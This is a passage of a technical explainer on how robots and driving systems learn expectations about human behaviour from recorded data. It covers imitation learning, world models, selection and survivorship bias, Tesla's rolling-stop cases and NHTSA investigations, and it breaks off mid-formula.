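# What robots and driving systems learn about normal human behaviour from where their data was recorded

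## How recordings become expectations about people

Robots, self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems learn much of their behaviour from recordings of people. Researchers call such machines embodied AI, meaning artificial intelligence that acts in the physical world through a body, such as a car or a pair of mechanical arms. A car that is merging has to predict whether the driver behind will brake, and a kitchen robot may have to predict how people usually pass each other a knife. Engineers can write these expectations as rules, and many products still contain some, but increasingly they fit a model to recorded footage or control signals. Patterns in these recordings become the model's behavioural prior, which is what it predicts people will do, or does itself, before it has evidence about the particular situation.

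That prior depends on who recorded whom, where, with what device and for what purpose, and on what they kept afterwards. A model learns directly only from what the dataset shows people doing, which is easy to confuse with what they usually do or what they ought to do.

### Where the recordings come from

Much driving data comes from fleets of test cars or customers' cars, which record the driver's steering and braking along with everyone who passes the camera. Companies and laboratories collect this data mostly to build better driving systems. People fit private dashcams to have evidence in case of an accident, so the clips that reach researchers often show accidents.

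Fixed cameras monitor streets, shops and stations for their owners and record whoever walks by. Researchers also set up fixed cameras around volunteers to film them doing a task.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, and their commands become training data. The operator, often a researcher or a hired worker, demonstrates a task by steering the robot with a virtual-reality controller or a matching set of "leader" arms.

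Egocentric video comes from a camera worn on the head or chest by the person doing the task. The wearers are volunteers or paid workers who cook, clean or assemble things so that a model can learn from how they use their hands. Web video is the least connected to robots, because people upload it to teach, sell or amuse, and model builders only later collect it for training.

The sources differ enormously in size. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, lists about 2,976 hours for AgiBot World Beta, one of the larger collections from real robots. Egocentric-100K, a collection of worn-camera video, has just over 100,000 hours, and the video model V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of Internet video. The survey attributes this pattern to cost, since every hour on a real robot requires hardware, an operator and someone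 to put the objects back. Model builders therefore tend to have the least say over the cheap, plentiful material.

### Copying recorded actions

A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot or car senses into its next action. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. Its plainest form, behaviour cloning, treats the demonstrations as a long list of questions and answers: the sensors registered this, and the person did that. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical paper, gives the objective in a form that needs little decoding:

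$$\hat{\pi}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}$$

There are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. At step $h$ of demonstration $i$, $x$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the person took, and $\pi(a\mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives that action. Training searches for the policy with the smallest total of $-\ln \pi(a\mid x)$ over all steps of all demonstrations. A recorded action adds nothing to the total if the policy gave it probability 1, about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

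Suppose that 80% of the drivers in a dataset pass cyclists closely and 20% hang back. The total training penalty is smallest for a policy that gives the close pass a probability of 80%. If the engineers then have each car take its most probable action, every car will pass closely every time, although only 80% of the drivers did. Policies that output a single number instead of a set of probabilities have a different problem. Under a squared-error penalty, they learn the average of what people did, which may be something nobody did. If half the drivers go left around a pole and half go right, the average path runs into the pole. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards generative policies, which can represent several distinct strategies at once.

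Nothing in the formula concerns whether passing closely was legal, considerate or wise. The recorded action is the right answer by definition.

A low total also doesn't guarantee competent driving. Demonstrations mostly show the situations a competent person gets into, but once the policy is steering, its own actions determine what its cameras record next. If the car drifts a little towards the kerb, the cameras show a view that few human drivers recorded, so the policy's next prediction is worse and the car drifts further. This is called compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces its documentation to 1988, when imitation learning began.

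Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on how an imitating policy's mistakes accumulate. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator met, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$, rather than $T\epsilon$, because a mistake at any step can lead to mistakes at all the remaining steps. With an invented error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the policy could make as many as 10 expected mistakes instead of 0.1.

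Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), puts the policy in control and records the situations it reaches. The expert supplies the correct action for each, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the task length $T$, as long as the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

The problem can be worse for actions that vary continuously, such as steering angles and joint movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances would die out by themselves. It helps if the policy commits to short sequences of actions, or if it draws actions from a richer probability distribution, as diffusion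 policies do. Ordinary behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations vary enough around the usual path. That variation depends on how the demonstrations were recorded, since an operator told to do the task cleanly and identically every time presumably supplies little of it.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a driving policy from comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot. One was trained only to imitate recordings, and the other two were trained in simulators built from recorded driving. On 1,500 held-out stretches of real driving, the imitation-only version came closest to the human trajectory, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. But in simulated tests, it passed only 5 of 24 for finding the lane centre and 8 of 20 for changing lanes. Both simulator-trained versions passed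 all 24 lane-centre tests, and they passed 20 and 19 of the lane-change tests. These tests cover only steering, but they are a good reason to distrust any claim that a policy drives well because it matches recordings well.

Practice of this kind corrects the drift but doesn't change the habits learned from human drivers. In comma.ai's simulators, a model of human driving supplied the correct action at each moment, as the expert does in DAgger. If the drivers in the data pass cyclists closely, a policy that recovers perfectly from its own errors will consistently pass them closely too.

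Compounding error is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise in use. In compounding error, the policy's own actions cause the shift, but a move to a new city or a new crowd also causes one.

### Predicting the next frames

A world model predicts how a scene will continue, often given an action the machine might take. To train one, engineers take a recorded clip and have the model reconstruct what came next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, states the loss for a model that generates driving video:

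$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(s)\,\lVert \hat{z}_{1:T}-z_{1:T}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_{1:T}$ is the recorded clip of $T$ frames in compressed numerical form. Training adds random noise to it, and $\hat{z}_{1:T}$ is the model's reconstruction of the original. The double bars denote the distance between the two, $\lambda(s)$ is a weight that depends on the noise stage $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples. The loss is zero when the reconstruction equals the recording.

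As with imitation, the loss does not measure whether people behave well. It rewards predicting whatever the clip shows, whether a pedestrian waits at the kerb or steps out between parked cars. It is also biased towards road surface and buildings, because every part of the picture counts equally and people take up few pixels. The Wisconsin team found that this produces good-looking video of routine driving but captures the movement of other road users poorly.

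Most video comes without any record of the actions behind it. According to Ye and colleagues, a model trained on such video learns how the world typically evolves but not which action causes a change. Developers therefore usually train a model first on a large amount of video, then on a smaller set with actions attached. The model thus learns what is typical largely from web and worn-camera footage, before it is trained on much data from the machine it will control.

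*WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for these models, lists three uses for them: generating extra training data for policies, simulating the real world to test policies, and helping robots plan their actions. A policy can therefore learn a model's wrong expectation about people in training, and testing may miss the error if the model used for the test has the same expectation.

Recordings also don't show how other people would have reacted to things that never happened. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem. One of their simulators shifts the camera's viewpoint over a real recorded scene, so when the simulated car swerves towards a neighbouring car, that car keeps to its recorded path. A learned world model can in principle generate a reaction, but it has to extrapolate from recorded encounters.

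### What a dataset keeps

Both objectives pull a model towards the frequencies in its data, so it matters how those frequencies arise. A selection effect is a distortion that appears because some behaviour or outcomes are more likely than others to end up on record. For any set of outcomes the arithmetic is short:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,k_i}{\sum_j p_j\,k_j}$$

The share $q_i$ of outcome $i$ in the dataset equals its real share $p_i$ times its chance $k_i$ of being kept, divided by the sum of this product over all outcomes.

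Two datasets recorded on the same roads can lead a model to very different predictions, depending on which events they keep. Suppose 1,000 dangerous moments occur and 10% end in a crash, giving 100 crashes and 900 safe endings. A dataset that keeps every safe ending but only 1% of the crashes holds 900 safe endings and one crash, so crashes make up about 0.1% of it. A dataset that keeps every crash but only 1% of the safe endings holds 100 crashes and nine safe endings, so crashes make up about 92%. A model fitted to the first dataset would predict that dangerous moments almost always end safely, while one fitted to the second would predict a crash in most of them.

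Collecting ten times as much footage under the same rules would still give 0.1%, because the keeping rates cancel only when they are equal. If somebody knows the rates, they can weight each clip by $1/k_i$ and recover the true shares, but in the first collection a single crash clip would have to stand for a hundred crashes. Reweighting can't recover an outcome whose keeping rate is zero. The rates are also usually unknown, since $k_i$ depends on whether a camera was there and running, whether anyone uploaded the file and whether a curator threw it out. Finding them is one task of a dataset audit, a systematic check of what a dataset contains, where it came from, or how models built on it perform elsewhere.

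Real datasets represent crashes and failures unevenly. Routine driving datasets contain almost no crashes, while accident datasets consist largely of them. In robotics, Ye and colleagues report that failed, near-failed and clumsy demonstrations are frequently discarded or given only a coarse label, which leaves a policy with little information about what to do after an object slips from its grip. Some developers have begun to keep the failures. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) reports that the company Physical Intelligence trained its robot model π0.7 partly on runs by its own policies, including mediocre ones, with labels for quality and speed.

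### What people do and what they approve of

A dataset with no selection effects would accurately show what people do, but not what they ought to do. Social psychologists have standard terms for this distinction, from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). A descriptive norm is what most people in a setting do, and an injunctive norm is what people in that setting think one ought to do. The two are easy to confuse because what most people do is usually what most people approve of.

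On American freeways, what many drivers do differs from what people approve of. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, surveyed 2,699 licensed drivers, and 48% said they had driven 15 miles per hour over a freeway limit at least once in the past 30 days. Yet 83% said that people important to them would disapprove of it. Only about 13% reported doing it regularly or fairly often, so the behaviour is common, but most drivers don't do it on most days, though self-reports probably understate it. 91% said that drivers in their area go too fast on freeways at least sometimes.

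The injunctive norm can also differ from the law. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) combined focus groups with a survey of over 16,000 drivers. Many participants regarded about 10 miles per hour over the limit as acceptable, and 49% of drivers agreed that going with the flow of traffic is safer for them than obeying the limit.

People also take cues from what others seem to do. Cialdini and colleagues left handbills on the windscreens of 139 visitors' cars in a hospital car park and watched who dropped them on the ground. When the floor was already covered in litter, 41% did, compared with 11% when it was clean. Among visitors who first saw a stranger drop a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%. The team interpreted this as the stranger's littering drawing attention to the state of the floor, though in the clean car park the difference between visitors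 who saw the stranger litter (6%) and those who did not (14%) was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, reports a 2021 replication in which the surroundings again affected littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to add to it.

A camera in the littered garage would have recorded a lot of littering but little sign of the widespread belief that littering is wrong. People mostly express disapproval off camera or keep it to themselves, although some researchers try to infer rules from behaviour.

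Embodied AI needs both kinds of norm, for different jobs. A car needs the descriptive norm, including speeding, to predict the traffic around it, but that norm may be a bad guide to how the car itself should drive. Suppose a company tells its test drivers never to exceed the limit and trains only on their driving. The driving policy would learn lawful speeds, but a prediction model that treated those drivers as typical would be wrong about much of the surrounding traffic.

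## Stop signs: when most recorded drivers break the rule

A stop sign requires drivers to halt completely, even at an empty junction. Many slow to a crawl and carry on, which Americans call a rolling stop. A company that trains cars on recorded driving may therefore find that the most common behaviour in its data is illegal. Tesla has had trouble with rolling stops twice, first with software its engineers wrote and later with software that learned from drivers.

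### The rolling stop that engineers wrote

In January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars in the United States because their Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software could roll through stop signs. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it and remains responsible for the car.

Tesla's cars rolled through some stop signs because of a feature the company had designed, not because they had picked up a bad habit from people. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, gives Tesla's own explanation. Tesla released the feature in October 2020, and it worked only under seven conditions. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction faces a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. The software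 had to detect no relevant moving cars, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, near the junction. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a complete stop.

Programmers wrote that list, presumably knowing that many people roll through empty junctions. No model had inferred the behaviour from recordings. The recall is therefore evidence of what Tesla considered acceptable, but not evidence about imitation learning.

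Tesla met NHTSA twice that January and decided on the recall the day after the second meeting. It knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. A software update switched the feature off.

A second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. According to Fortune (2023), the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop. This recall also came before the version of FSD that Tesla presented as learning to drive from people.

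### The version that learned from drivers

Musk showed that version, FSD 12, in an August 2023 livestream from a car driving around Palo Alto. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Musk said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of hand-written control code and version 12 had almost none. The new version had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. It had learned from video recorded by Tesla cars.

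At one stop sign the car slowed, drove over the painted line and continued without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team and was in the car, said only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, according to data Tesla had analysed. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

This is much better evidence of imitation than the recall is. If Musk's description is right, the car had no rolling-stop feature to enable but rolled anyway, despite training meant to prevent it. But one junction isn't enough to show why, and the car may have estimated the line's position wrongly.

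The 0.5% figure is shakier, and for now it is best read as a rough description of Tesla's data. It comes from a spoken remark, and Kothari's account gives no sample size, location or definition of a stop. The definition could change the figure a lot, because a car's speed log can show it creeping at half a mile per hour when an observer on the pavement would count it as stopped. The figure also depends on whether Tesla counted drivers who had to wait for somebody else. Tesla owners may drive differently from other people, and the clips Tesla analysed may not be typical even of them. An independent roadside study would have to settle these points before its result could confirm or contradict Elluswamy's.

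### Rule-breaking in a public dataset

For some other rules, outsiders can check the data. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measures two kinds of rule-breaking in the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which has 103,354 20-second segments from six American cities.

The team scored following distance against the rule of thumb that a car should stay three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. They divided the actual gap by the distance the car would cover in three seconds, and capped the score at 1. Just over half of the drivers kept the full distance, and the average score was 0.867. The speed score was the limit divided by the car's speed, also capped at 1. It averaged 0.967, and drivers kept to the limit in more than 60% of cases. Few scores were below 0.75, which corresponds to driving a third over the limit (the paper says a quarter). The team left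 out cars travelling at less than 80% of the limit, to exclude parked and queueing traffic, so the share obeying the limit would be higher if slow drivers were counted.

Most drivers in this dataset obeyed each rule, so a policy that copied the majority would obey both. A policy that learned the average speed might still exceed the limit. If 60% of drivers do 30 mph in a 30 mph zone and the other 40% do 36 mph, the average is 32.4 mph. If Elluswamy's figure is even roughly right, most drivers break the rule at stop signs, so either kind of policy would do worse there.

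### Making rare stops count for more

Kothari doesn't report how Tesla trained FSD to stop. One standard method is reweighting, which makes each example of the rare behaviour count more in training. If $p$ is the share of clips that show a full stop, and engineers want full stops to make up a share $s$ of the training signal, each one has to count $w$ times as much as any other clip:

$$w=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

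With $p=0.005$ and $s=0.5$, the weight is 199. Out of 100,000 clips, 500 show a full stop, and giving each a weight of 199 makes them count as much as the other 99,500 clips together.

Even this may not be enough, because stopping and rolling now carry equal weight. A policy that picks actions at random according to their probabilities would stop at about half the signs. To make it stop 99 times in 100, each full stop would need a weight of 19,701. A policy that always takes its most probable action needs a weight only slightly above 199, but then a small error in the estimated probabilities is enough to turn a stop into a roll.

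Such large weights also make the training data much noisier. A common formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 100,000 clips are worth about as much as 1,990 equally weighted ones for estimating an average. A clip of a stalled car mislabelled as a full stop would also count 199 times.

The few drivers who stopped may also have had a reason to. Suppose another vehicle is crossing in 10,000 of the clips, and 400 of those drivers stopped. In the other 90,000 clips the junction was empty, and only 100 drivers stopped. If each full stop gets a weight of 199, stops make up half of the training signal overall, as intended, but they make up 89% of it when a vehicle is crossing and only 18% at empty junctions. The policy mostly learns to stop for traffic, which it should do anyway, and its most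 probable action at an empty junction is still to roll through.

Engineers who notice this can weight the two situations separately. Each full stop at an empty junction would then need a weight of 899 for full stops to make up half of the weighted examples there, and the policy would learn to make them from only 100 clips. If the drivers in those clips were lost or looking at a phone, the policy might also learn to linger.

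Reweighted data also overstate how often other drivers stop. A model trained on them would predict that about half of all drivers stop, and a car relying on that prediction might pull out in front of one who doesn't. The weights should therefore be used only to train the part of the system that chooses the car's own actions.

It may be better to change the recordings. A company could discard the rolling stops, or pay drivers to stop properly at a few thousand junctions, including empty ones. Paying drivers costs more than changing a number in the training code, but it supplies new examples, which reweighting can't. Discarding clips carries some of the same risk as reweighting, since the drivers who remain in the data may be unusual in other ways.

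### Supervising the traffic light directly

In *RedLight-VLA* (August 2026), Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues at Qualcomm and its driving-software businesses tested a milder form of reweighting together with another correction. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which combines camera images and route information in a small language model and outputs the car's path for the next few seconds.

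The reweighting emphasizes clips in which the recorded driver brakes or sets off. Hard braking appears in about 1.5% of frames and setting off from rest in about 2.8%. No clip can count more than 15 times as much as an ordinary one. At Tesla's reported frequency of 0.5%, giving full stops the maximum weight would raise their share of the training signal to only about 7%. The weights also depend on how the car moved, not whether the movement was lawful, so braking for a red light is weighted the same as braking for a car that cuts in.

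The other correction is to also train the model to identify whether a relevant traffic light is red or green and where the stop line is. The path-planning part of the model can then use this information. The car's existing perception software provides the labels, so nobody has to add them by hand, but its mistakes go into the training too.

The team compared the planned paths with what human drivers had done in the same recordings:

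| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary training | Light and line supervision | Supervision and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path crosses the line at red, though the driver stayed behind it | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Planned path nearly stops at green, though the driver went on | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Error in speed at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |

The reduction at red lights is only half a percentage point, and false stops at green rose by slightly more. Sudhakar and colleagues give no margins of error, and they did not score reweighting alone on these measures. With both corrections, the average distance between planned and recorded positions over three seconds fell from 0.274 to 0.247 metres in scenes with a traffic light or stop line. It fell just as much in other scenes, from 0.268 to 0.241 metres, so most of that gain has little to do with traffic rules.

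All of these tests are open-loop, meaning the policy never steers. Experiments by comma.ai showed that a policy can match recordings closely and still drive badly when in control.

The model is still trained to match the path the human drove, and the red-light score counts a crossing by the model only if the human stayed behind the line. This works at red lights because most drivers wait. But where nearly everyone rolls through a stop sign, a model could locate the stop line perfectly and still learn to roll over it. The paper acknowledges that the policy can't produce a behaviour that is missing from the logs.

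### Tesla's "high quality" drivers and the US investigation

Tesla presents FSD as learning from good driving rather than copying all drivers equally. According to Kothari, Musk stressed data quality on the 2023 livestream and said that adding lots of mediocre driving doesn't make the system drive better. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company prepared to win approval from European regulators, describes FSD as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans" and lists obedience to traffic rules and signals among the properties that emerge from this. The phrase implies that somebody decides which driving is good enough to copy, which is a deliberate selection effect of the kind described in the previous section. What the car learns about stop signs then depends on whether a smooth, uneventful rolling stop counts as high quality.

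The same document includes a request for FSD to be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic. To support this, Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which FSD was over the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median of the traffic around it. The test compares FSD only with other drivers, so it can't show whether the speed was lawful or safe.

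In the United States, NHTSA has been investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD since 7 October 2025. The investigation, PE25012, covers about 2.88 million cars. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes or fires, with 23 injuries. The most common complaints are that cars drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

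Bad habits learned from people are a poor explanation for these incidents, because most drivers stop at red lights and hardly anyone drives on the wrong side of the road. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, which suggests a problem with recognising that junction's signals or layout. At least some cars appear to have stopped fully and then set off while the light was still red. A learned policy might do that if it had learned to associate setting off with some other cue, such as movement in the next lane, but NHTSA has not published a cause. The agency doesn't list rolling through stop signs among the violations, although its definition of the alleged defect is broad enough to include it.

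The investigation still appears to be at its first stage, a preliminary evaluation. In January 2026, Tesla said it had 8,313 records left to check by hand, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The records came from a keyword search that mostly returned unrelated material, so the number is not a count of violations. On 4 March, NHTSA's second extension memo (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April for its last answers. Later that month, the agency upgraded an FSD investigation concerning poor visibility, which Electrek describes as separate from the traffic-violation inquiry.

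A fatal crash at a stop sign in New Jersey is also weak evidence about whether driving systems imitate human drivers. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the July 2025 crash to a federal report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on. The public record doesn't show whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or the older Autopilot, so we can't tell whether the system had learned anything about stop signs from human drivers.

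### Driving as people do or as the law says

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that cars should follow the law. In Streetsblog's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws*, published shortly before the 2022 recall, he points out that the laws are public and the cars can determine their location, so a company can program them to comply even where rules differ between states. He disputes the usual defence of a rolling stop, that nobody is there, because the car can't verify this when someone may step out from behind a bush and the software is known to have defects. Deliberately breaking the law with an imperfect system also gives the public and regulators a reason to distrust it.

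Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, disagreed when NHTSA made Tesla turn off its rolling-stop feature. In the comments under his *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022), he argues that rolling stops at deserted junctions are safe. He points out that many countries rarely use stop signs, preferring give-way signs or roundabouts, and have better safety records than the United States. He adds that a car at the feature's top speed could stop in 1.1 feet.

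That distance is about right for hard braking on a dry road, but it leaves out how far the car travels before it detects the danger. At 5.6 mph, each tenth of a second of delay adds about 0.8 feet. The total is still short, so Templeton is probably right that the feature added little risk when the sensors worked. Koopman's objection concerns cases when the sensors fail. Templeton replies that a total failure of perception is dangerous everywhere the car drives.

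The comparison with other countries is less convincing. Everyone expects drivers to roll through a give-way sign, but a pedestrian at an American stop sign may step out because the law requires the car to stop. The comparison may still show that America has too many stop signs. A fleet also behaves more uniformly than individual drivers, who decide at each junction whether to roll, because one policy can make the same choice in every car that runs it.

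The case for following the law seems stronger for stop signs than for speed limits, since a full stop takes a few seconds and doesn't require other drivers to cooperate. A car that keeps to the speed limit while everyone else exceeds it may disrupt traffic, which is one reason Bogdoll and colleagues want automated cars to take account of how far people bend rules. Many drivers in the AAA Foundation's survey also thought it safer to keep up with traffic, but evidence for that would have to compare similar cars on similar roads, some driving at the limit and others at the speed of traffic.

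Tesla's crash figures don't make that comparison. The European dashboard reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The company acknowledges that these figures don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and drivers may choose to use FSD when driving is easier. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called Tesla's safety statistics for FSD misleading and incomplete. Even a fair overall comparison wouldn't show whether exceeding the limit had prevented or caused crashes.

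The two sides also disagree about who should decide. American states make the rules for drivers, while NHTSA oversees the safety of vehicles. Templeton objected to the recall as a new use of federal power, since the agency had never stopped companies from selling cars that can do 100 mph. Koopman agrees that NHTSA can't enforce state traffic laws, but says it can call a design unsafe for breaking many of them.

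That division of labour is harder to maintain when there is no human driver to ticket. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools while driving themselves (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to video. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

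## Crashes missing from driving video

Recorded driving contains plenty of speeding and rolling stops but almost no crashes. A car that uses a world model to compare possible actions needs the model to predict bad outcomes as well as good ones. In November 2026, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reported that two leading models usually fail to predict a real crash even half a second before impact.

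### Why recorded danger ends safely

Crashes are rare on public roads, and researchers can't cause them on purpose. The people who record driving data also prevent many of them. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a test car, the safety driver brakes, and the dataset gains a clip that ends without a collision. The Wisconsin team calls the result survivorship bias, because a model learns what follows a dangerous moment only from moments that ended safely.

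In driving video, many dangerous moments end safely because somebody brakes or swerves. Drivers nearly always do so in time, so the recordings have almost no examples of what happens when they don't. A model can therefore learn that these moments end safely without learning that braking or swerving is often the reason.

The team names nuScenes, NAVSIM and OpenDV as datasets with this problem. The first two are carefully labelled, while OpenDV comes from the web. In *ReSim* (2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues describe OpenDV as the largest public dataset of driving video, with 1,700 hours of front-camera footage from around the world. They say that driving world models typically learn from a mixture of labelled datasets and web video. According to their comparison, both models that the Wisconsin team tested, Vista (2024) and GEM (2025), had trained on nuScenes.

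### Predicting a hundred real crashes

The Wisconsin team took 100 clips from MM-AU, a dataset of dashcam accident videos. In each clip, the car carrying the camera crashes. Each model received a single frame and the path the car then took, but nothing about how anyone else would move. It then generated 25 frames, or about four seconds of video. The team started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and labelled by hand whether each generated video showed a collision. The labelling tool hid the models' names and shuffled the order.

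When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the clips and GEM in 12%. A third model, which the team had also trained on accident videos, did so in 86%. Vista and GEM improved as the impact approached, but their rates stayed low at all four starting points. With 100 clips, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 5–16%, 7–20% and 78–91%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The unpredictability of other drivers doesn't explain it either, because a car at 30 mph covers about 22 feet in half a second, and few people could even start to brake in that time.

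When Vista or GEM avoided the crash, the generated video differed from what really happened. In one clip, a van crosses in front of the camera car and the two collide. In Vista's version, the van vanishes. In GEM's, the camera car stops, although the path it was given continues. In another clip, the camera car runs into the back of the car ahead. In Vista's version, the car ahead keeps pace, so the gap never closes, and in GEM's it accelerates away.

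In the most common failure, the camera car left its given path, often by slowing or stopping. In another common failure, both vehicles moved in step or the scene froze. These two failures together account for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for each model. In roughly another quarter, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared.

Only some of these failures are mistakes about other people, so "optimism" is a loose name for the whole set. When the camera car stops but should keep going, the model has failed to follow its instructions, and the "freezing" category includes videos that became incoherent. Yang and colleagues also found that Vista often fails to follow an instruction to steer somewhere dangerous. This may have the same cause, since its training data contain little dangerous steering.

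The path given to the models may also have affected the result. It consists of four positions, and judging by the frame spacing, the first is about 0.8 seconds after the start, so in the half-second test all four show where the car went after the crash. A model trained on accident videos could have learned to associate a sudden halt with a collision, while Vista and GEM may have treated the same positions as an instruction to brake. A cleaner test would extend the car's earlier path as if it had hit nothing.

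It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from crashes in particular. The third model was trained on other clips from MM-AU, while Vista and GEM presumably weren't trained on this kind of footage. The Wisconsin team doesn't report results for a version of its own model trained without the accident videos, which would have settled the question.

Standard tests of video quality would not have exposed the problem. Among the eight earlier models that Yang and colleagues compared with their own, Vista produced the videos closest to real footage on both measures. In *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), people rate generated driving videos for "behavioral safety", with low marks for sudden collisions, so a model that correctly predicts a crash could score worse than one that makes the van vanish. This rating measures whether the people in the video drive as they should, so it is a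 poor test of a model meant to predict what they will do.

### Training on accident videos

The Wisconsin team calls its model neutral, meaning it should favour neither safe nor unsafe endings. The team started from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator, and cut 7,700 training clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash and the other 1,745 show ordinary driving from the beginning of the same accident videos. Because most driving is straight, the team repeated every clip of a turn five times. After that, crashes made up 41% of the training examples.

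The team first trained the whole generator to reconstruct driving video from both sources. They then froze it and trained an added network that takes in the camera car's path and boxes marking where other road users are. In many clips, they removed the boxes from a random frame onwards so that the model also learned to continue a scene without data on where other road users go.

The second stage also changes the training loss, to counter its neglect of road users. Each element of the compressed video now gets a weight:

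$$W = 1 + q\,\bar{A}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is larger where there is a box, and $q$ is 1 for frames where the model receives the boxes and 0 otherwise. This gives road users more weight without reducing the weight of the background.

Since $q$ is 0 when the boxes are missing, the extra weight applies only when the model is given everyone's future positions. It trains the model to draw a given movement well, not to predict one. Consistent with this, generated vehicles and pedestrians followed prescribed paths more closely with the extra weight, but the team doesn't report its effect on the crash test, where the model had no boxes for future frames. The 86% is probably due mostly to the accident videos.

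The drawback is that the model sometimes predicts crashes that don't happen. On 50 ordinary clips from MM-AU, it generated a collision in four (8%), compared with one each for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model generated more than one false collision. The new model's videos were similar in quality to the older models' videos or better.

With only 50 clips, the true rate of false collisions on dashcam footage could be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Even 8% is a lot for a system that runs all the time, because an hour of driving contains 900 four-second stretches. At that rate, the model would predict 72 crashes an hour in ordinary traffic, and at 1% it would predict nine.

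The ordinary clips are also easy to tell from imminent crashes. They come from the earliest part of each accident video, before anything goes wrong, whereas half a second before impact the other vehicle is usually very close. The team didn't test the model on near misses, which look just as dangerous but end safely and would be much harder to tell from crashes. The model may therefore predict a crash whenever another vehicle gets close.

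Labelling by hand adds some uncertainty. The label covers the whole four seconds, so a predicted collision that involves the wrong car and happens two seconds late still counts as correct. The team gives no measure of agreement between labellers, and someone who knows the models might recognise their visual style even with the names hidden. Labelling errors are unlikely to account for a gap of 74 percentage points, but one or two would noticeably change a count of four false collisions in 50.

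### Choosing between two actions

A car could use a world model by generating a video for each action it is considering and taking the action with the best result. The Wisconsin team tested this with software that detects road users in the generated video, estimates how close they come and gives each action a score:

$$R = S\cdot\frac{5M+5P+2C}{12}$$

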